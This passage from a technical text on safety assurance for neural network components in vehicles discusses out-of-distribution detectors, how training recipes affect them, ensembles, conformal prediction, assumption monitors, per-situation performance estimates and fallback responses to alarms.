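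Wang's equivariant network also gains a guarantee for every orientation by making an assumption about symmetry. For many properties, though, no formula is available. An aircraft's position on a runway does not depend on the time of day, but nobody can write down how the time of day changes each pixel. This is the main example in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022), where a network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading angle from a camera image. Valentin wants these quantities to have separate internal variables, which should carry no information about lighting or location.

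Valentin proposes to check this by trying to predict properties such as the time of day from the internal variables with a linear model. The prediction should fail. In another of his tests, the team leaves random combinations of properties out of the training data and evaluates the network on them. The training data might include large offsets at noon and small offsets at dusk, for example, but no large offsets at dusk.

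These tests can check an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden in the weights, but a component can pass them and still violate the assumption. A linear model can miss curved relationships. If an internal variable is high at dawn and dusk and low at noon, a straight line fitted to its values over the day can be flat, even though the variable depends on the time of day. The designer must also know which properties should not matter, because the tests don't cover any property left off the list.

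### How run-time detectors score an input

Most run-time monitors for neural networks are OOD detectors. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$, accepts the input if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and raises an alarm otherwise.

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is its highest softmax probability. It takes almost no computation, but the straight-line result for ReLU networks showed that it can be very high far from the training data.

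Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The features are usually the values $z$ in the layer just before the output. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training features and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. It measures distance in standard deviations, so a small step in a direction in which the training data hardly vary counts as large. A different method uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example.

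A distance in feature space can only reveal differences that the features preserve. The speed estimator with weights (0.5, 0.5) is in effect a tiny network whose only feature is the weighted sum. When the second sensor fails at 10 m/s, the feature is 5, the same as for two healthy sensors at 5 m/s. A detector that uses only this feature would not flag the failure, although the estimate is half the true speed. Valentin treats this problem, known as feature collapse, as a separate risk and proposes testing for it by withholding a section of the training data.

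A detector that monitors the raw readings would immediately flag the disagreement between the sensors. With noise of 0.1 m/s per sensor, the difference between healthy sensors has a standard deviation of 0.14 m/s, so a difference of 10 m/s is about 70 standard deviations from normal. But the detector would raise the same alarm for the estimator with weights (1, 0), whose output is still correct. Whether the alarm is useful therefore depends on the training choice that determined the weights.

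### What no detector can learn

Some limits apply to every detector, whatever it measures. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar inputs and $Q$ that of unfamiliar ones. The total variation distance $TV(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. A detector raises its alarm on some set $A$, so

$$Q(A) \leq P(A) + TV(P,Q)$$

A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the distance between the training distribution and the new one. Suppose the frames from a slightly rainier autumn differ from the training frames by a distance of 0.2. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can then flag at most 25% of the autumn frames, even if its designers know both distributions exactly.

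In practice, designers don't know $Q$ and have only a finite sample from $P$. A useful detector must accept familiar images outside that sample, but the sample doesn't show exactly where the familiar images end, so the detector could also accept unfamiliar ones. Designers can rule this out only by assuming something about unfamiliar inputs, for example that they lie far from all training features. This resembles the no-free-lunch theorem. A detector that works on one kind of unfamiliar input needs a new argument or test for another kind.

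### How 56 training recipes affect 21 detectors

Researchers usually evaluate out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on a network trained in a standard way, whereas a product team tunes its training recipe for accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger) measured how much that difference matters by running 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes varied in augmentation, training schedule and loss, and some used adversarial training, which adds small disturbances to the training images, chosen to make errors more likely. None of the networks had been optimised for OOD detection.

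The unfamiliar images came from eight test sets, which Krumpl and his co-authors sorted into four groups: near (new objects that resemble the familiar classes), far (such as textures), extreme (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes) and synthetic (artificial images, including some that imitate sensor failures). They scored each detector by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one.

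Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard recipe and then declined slightly, with the turning point at 76.19% accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Over all networks it was 0.04, so anyone who computed only the overall figure would have concluded that the two were unrelated.

The second correlation is so weak that we can infer little from it about any particular recipe, but the individual networks differ greatly. The table gives their accuracy on familiar images and their AUC averaged over all detectors and test sets. The first row is adversarial training with the size of the disturbance set to zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

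| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUC of the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.9% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.3% |

MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. AugMix mixes several altered copies of the same image. The last three rows are complete recipes from popular software libraries. The A1 and A1h networks have almost identical accuracy, but the average AUC of their detectors differs by 9 points, so a team that compared the two by held-out accuracy would have had no reason to prefer A1.

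The paper attributes the decline to strong regularisation, as in MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. This regularisation squeezes the network's features together and narrows the range of its highest scores, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. AugMix shows that higher accuracy need not have this effect.

Suppose a detector's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, and its threshold allows 5% false alarms. With an AUC of 88.9%, it would catch 53% of unfamiliar images, and with an AUC of 74.3%, it would catch 24%. Replacing ordinary training with TorchVision 2 would raise accuracy by 5 points but cut the number of unfamiliar images it catches by more than half. These figures are averages over many detectors, so a particular one could lose more or less.

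A confidence threshold chosen for one network may also be wrong for its replacement. The TorchVision 2 network has a calibration error of 41 points, meaning its stated confidence differs from its actual accuracy by 41 points on average. The network is wrong on only 19% of the images, so overconfidence can account for at most 19 of those points, and its confidence must often be far too low. If a team kept the old threshold, the monitor could start rejecting many ordinary images that the new network classifies correctly.

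### Which detector for which recipe?

Krumpl and his co-authors also used an analysis of variance to break down the variation in AUC. The type of unfamiliar image (near, far, extreme or synthetic) explained 34.2% of it, the recipe alone 9.7% and the detector alone 7.1%. Some detectors suit some recipes better than others, and this interaction explained 21.1%, more than the separate effects of recipe and detector combined. Without the near test sets, on which all methods struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33.4%.

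With 56 recipes and 21 detectors, there are so many combinations that some interaction would appear by chance. Based on the published figures, chance would produce about 2.5 of the 21.1 points, so most of the effect is real. The paper also treats the three-way interaction between recipe, detector and type of image, at 8.7%, as systematic, but that claim is much weaker because chance would produce about 7.5 of those points.

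Each recipe is represented by a single trained network, so an effect of the random seed would look like an effect of the recipe. The largest differences in the table are probably too big to come from the seed, but small ones could easily come from it. For example, the network trained with PixMix, another augmentation method, for 90 passes through the data had an accuracy of 77.4% and an average AUC of 88.1%, while the one trained for 180 passes had 78.2% and 87.3%.

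SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations before computing a score, had the best average rank. Like several other leading methods, it worked best on the standard recipe, and its performance varied widely on others. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, came second and was more consistent: its AUC on other recipes was on average only 1.7 points lower than on the standard one. The paper advises teams with customised recipes to prefer methods based on distances or feature statistics, or to test detectors on their own network.

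For safety, the choice also depends on which errors the monitor should catch. GRAM separated correctly classified familiar images from misclassified ones with an AUC of 50.0%, no better than chance, so it would not help detect a familiar sign that the network misreads. The network's own confidence did much better, at 84.8%. Confidence also separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUC of 90.7%, but it was much worse at separating them from misclassified familiar ones (67.7%). A car that needs warnings about both unfamiliar and misclassified images might need two monitors, and it would then get the false alarms of both.

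A supplier who changes the training recipe therefore has to retest the monitor as well as the network. The study covers one architecture in detail and includes only a preliminary check on transformers. The researchers also tuned some of the detectors' settings on samples of unfamiliar images, an advantage that detectors in real use lack.

### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input and treats disagreement between their outputs as a warning. The networks usually differ only in the random seed used to train them, so the warning relies on the same kind of differences that the retraining experiments found.

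An alarm based on disagreement between ensemble members can work well for speed estimators. If one member has the weights (0.5, 0.5) and another has (1, 0), they agree as long as both sensors work. If the second sensor fails and reads zero at 10 m/s, one member estimates 5 m/s and the other 10 m/s, and the gap triggers the alarm. But if every member starts with weights close to zero, training brings them all near (0.5, 0.5). They then all wrongly estimate about 5 m/s, and the alarm doesn't trigger.

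Write the output of member $i$ as

$$\hat{y}_i = y + b + e_i$$

where $y$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. Disagreement between members depends only on the $e_i$. If $b$ is −5 m/s and the individual errors are around 0.1 m/s, the ensemble looks very certain. Adding members makes the average more precise but leaves $b$ unchanged.

Ensemble members are likely to make the same errors when they share training data, architecture and preprocessing. Weight decay can increase this risk. In the speed estimator, it slowly erased the influence of the starting weights, which makes the component more predictable but also removes the differences between members that the ensemble needs.

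Valentin's proposed model includes an ensemble of artificially diverse members. Different architectures or sensors could also help. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much computation. If the hardware runs the members one after another, the extra delay can destabilise a closed loop, as in the taxiing example.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to an ordinary network. The team sets aside $n$ examples that it did not use for training and records a score for each, such as the size of the network's error. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, it takes the score with rank

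$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest. With 99 examples and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 95th. If that score is 0.14 m/s and the network estimates a closing speed of 12 m/s, the method outputs the interval from 11.86 to 12.14 m/s. The true speed will lie inside such intervals at least 95% of the time.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption about the network, which makes it attractive for a component that nobody fully understands.

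But exchangeability fails when the distribution changes. Suppose the team collected the 99 examples with working sensors. After the second sensor fails, the estimator with weights (0.5, 0.5) outputs an interval from 4.86 to 5.14 m/s when the true speed is 10 m/s. The interval is as narrow as before, so the planner cannot detect the problem from its width.

The same method can serve as an OOD detector. If $s_i$ measures how unusual example $i$ looks, the new input receives the value

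$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $p \leq \alpha$. For familiar inputs, exchangeability limits the false-alarm rate to $\alpha$. No such limit applies to missed detections, which depend on how well the score separates the two kinds of input. A score of random numbers would satisfy the guarantee on false alarms and detect nothing.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If night driving makes up a tenth of the data, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate overall could have a rate of 1% by day and 41% at night. Frames from a single drive are also not exchangeable with calibration images from many different trips, since fog in one frame usually means fog in the next.

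Adaptive versions widen the interval after each error and narrow it after each success, so that the long-run error rate stays near the target even when conditions change. They need the true value soon after each prediction. A car can observe it after forecasting where another vehicle will be in two seconds, but for most traffic signs it gets no feedback on which ones it misread.

### How many alarms are correct?

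Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0080}{0.0575} \approx 14\%$$

Among 10,000 inputs, the monitor raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, and it misses 20 unfamiliar inputs. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% with no drop in detection. If 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, 64% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. A test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images makes the monitor look far better, because 94% of its alarms would be correct.

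At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame means an average of one false alarm every two seconds. A team could require three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 13 minutes, but the chance of catching an unfamiliar object would drop from 80% in a single frame to 51% in any given three frames. In practice, false alarms would fall by less, because frames are not independent and a strange but harmless shadow can cause an alarm in all three.

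In this calculation, an alarm counts as correct if the input was unfamiliar, even if the network handled it properly. If the network handles half of the unfamiliar inputs properly, about 7% of all alarms flag a wrong output caused by novelty.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

Another kind of monitor checks whether the assumptions behind a safety proof hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that nobody can say how far an unfamiliar picture of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. To make this connection explicit, engineers using their method first prove that a model of the system is safe under stated assumptions, such as measurement noise staying below a limit. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine the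 estimates.

If the proof needs all the assumptions, the simplest way to estimate the probability that they all hold is to multiply their individual probabilities. Ten assumptions at 95% each give about 60%, but this treats them as independent. Depending on how they are related, the true probability could be anywhere between 50% and 95%.

The probabilities have to be trustworthy, and an overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore define a one-sided error for a monitor $M$ of assumption $A$:

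$$CCE(M, A) = \max_{p \in [0,1]} \left[\,p - \Pr(A \mid M = p)\,\right]$$

Suppose a monitor outputs 90% in situations where the assumption holds 70% of the time, and is exactly right in all other situations. Its one-sided error is 20 points. If those situations make up 1% of operation, its average error is only 0.2 points, so the usual average would hide the overconfidence.

In tests on a hill-climbing car and an underwater vehicle, both steered by neural networks, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the separate ones and predicted safety violations. The proof covers the actual trained controller, with whatever weights the seed and settings produced, which is an advantage over reasoning about the training pipeline. However, the method needs a model that software can verify, and Ruchkin and colleagues started with simple, low-dimensional models because verification scales poorly.

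The monitor also needs assumptions whose failure usually leads to danger. If engineers could prove safety only for sensors without any noise, the monitor would raise an alarm almost all the time. It can check only assumptions that appear in the proof. If an image network feeds the controller and the proof treats it as a sensor with limited noise, the monitor can detect a shortcut in that network only when the shortcut breaks the noise limit, and somebody has to check that limit without knowing the true values.

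### Performance in each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tests the assumption that a component performs equally well throughout its operational design domain. It divides the domain into situations, such as rain at night, and uses field data to estimate the component's success rate in each. This shows where an overall average success rate is misleading, but it does not raise alarms about individual inputs.

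They applied it to an object detector on 10,000 images from a collection of US driving scenes. The table shows how many of the labelled people the detector found.

| Situation | People | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 22.7% |

The fog result barely affects the average because only 22 of the people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. If a tenth of the people a car encountered were in such fog, the overall detection rate would fall to about 61%.

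For each situation, CUBICS also gives an uncertainty, $u = 2/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of cases. The uncertainty is 0.0001 for the whole dataset and 0.083 for fog at dawn or dusk. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations into one estimate, they got the same detection rate as before but 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined estimate includes uncertainty about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs.

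They cite the fog case as one that needs more testing, but the data already suggest a real weakness. If the 22 people are independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below 65%. If several of them stood together in one image, the evidence is weaker. Even if the detector had found all 22, the team could only have concluded that it finds more than 87% of people in such fog.

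CUBICS depends on correct labels for the situations. Suppose 22 people from clear daytime images, half a percent of that group, are put in the fog group by mistake. The measured detection rate in fog rises from 23% to about 44%, and by the formula above the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.043. Herd and colleagues conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. This seems too optimistic for rare situations, since the estimated detection rate in this example is too high and its uncertainty too low.

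Within each situation, the method treats all cases as exchangeable. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores whether a missed pedestrian was near or far, and that misses may cluster, for instance among people in dark clothes at night. Defining situations more finely would help, but ten conditions with three values each already give 59,049 combinations, most with hardly any data. The method also gives old and new observations equal weight, so it reacts slowly if performance drifts, and it has no category for unforeseen situations.

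### Forecasting danger instead of novelty

A monitor can also predict whether the system is about to become unsafe, regardless of whether its inputs are novel. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin et al., 2025) describes a monitor that forecasts the paths of vehicles and checks whether the forecast breaks a safety rule. It uses adaptive conformal prediction to allow for errors in the forecast, and keeps learning from new data so that the error margins don't become too wide.

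Suppose the forecast puts a car 3 metres from an obstacle at the closest point, with an error margin of 2 metres. The car is safe even in the worst case, so the monitor raises no alarm, however strange the obstacle looks. If the margin grows to 4 metres, the monitor raises an alarm. This fits the system-level view of Sinha and colleagues, in which an unfamiliar bird far from a drone is no reason to land.

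The approach can only work if the forecast includes the relevant objects. In Tempe, a safety monitor using the predictions of Uber's software would have raised few alarms until the last 1.5 seconds before impact. An independent sensor or a simple rule, such as braking for anything solid ahead, would have been less vulnerable to the same fault.

A single score would be a misleading way to compare these monitors because they detect different events. An OOD detector needs no model of the vehicle and can warn before anyone knows what the danger is, but many of its alarms are irrelevant. Alarms from a monitor based on a proof or a forecast are easier to interpret, but the monitor relies on a model that may be wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

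### What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the system does something safer in response. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment what the system should do immediately and how to repair the underlying problem later. The immediate options include slowing down, stopping, switching to a simpler controller and asking a person for help, but each can also cause accidents.

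Stopping is reasonable in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. At the alarm rates calculated above, a system makes about six unnecessary stops for every justified one, so stopping reduces total harm only if a justified stop prevents more than about six times as much harm as an unnecessary one causes. Slowing down does less harm than stopping when the alarm is false, and gives the detector more frames in which to recognise the object.

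Developers may respond to false alarms by weakening the fallback, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking.

If a driver needs four seconds to look up and understand the situation before taking over, a car at 30 m/s travels 120 metres in that time with no one in control. Drivers may learn to ignore the warning if false alarms are frequent. Remote assistants can also make mistakes, as in Waymo's school-bus case in Austin.

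A backup controller can help only if the system switches to it early enough. In the earlier braking example, the car needs 34 metres to stop, so an alarm 25 metres before an obstacle comes too late for braking alone. If the backup uses the same camera as the main controller, a dirty lens can disable both. All the cars in a fleet usually run the same monitor, so a sudden fog could stop hundreds of them at once and block the road for ambulances.

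A team can study these risks in the same closed-loop simulations it uses for the network. The simulations should include the fallback, realistic delays and the expected number of false alarms. The team should compare total harm with and without the monitor, because a test that only counts detected out-of-distribution inputs would miss every accident the fallback causes.
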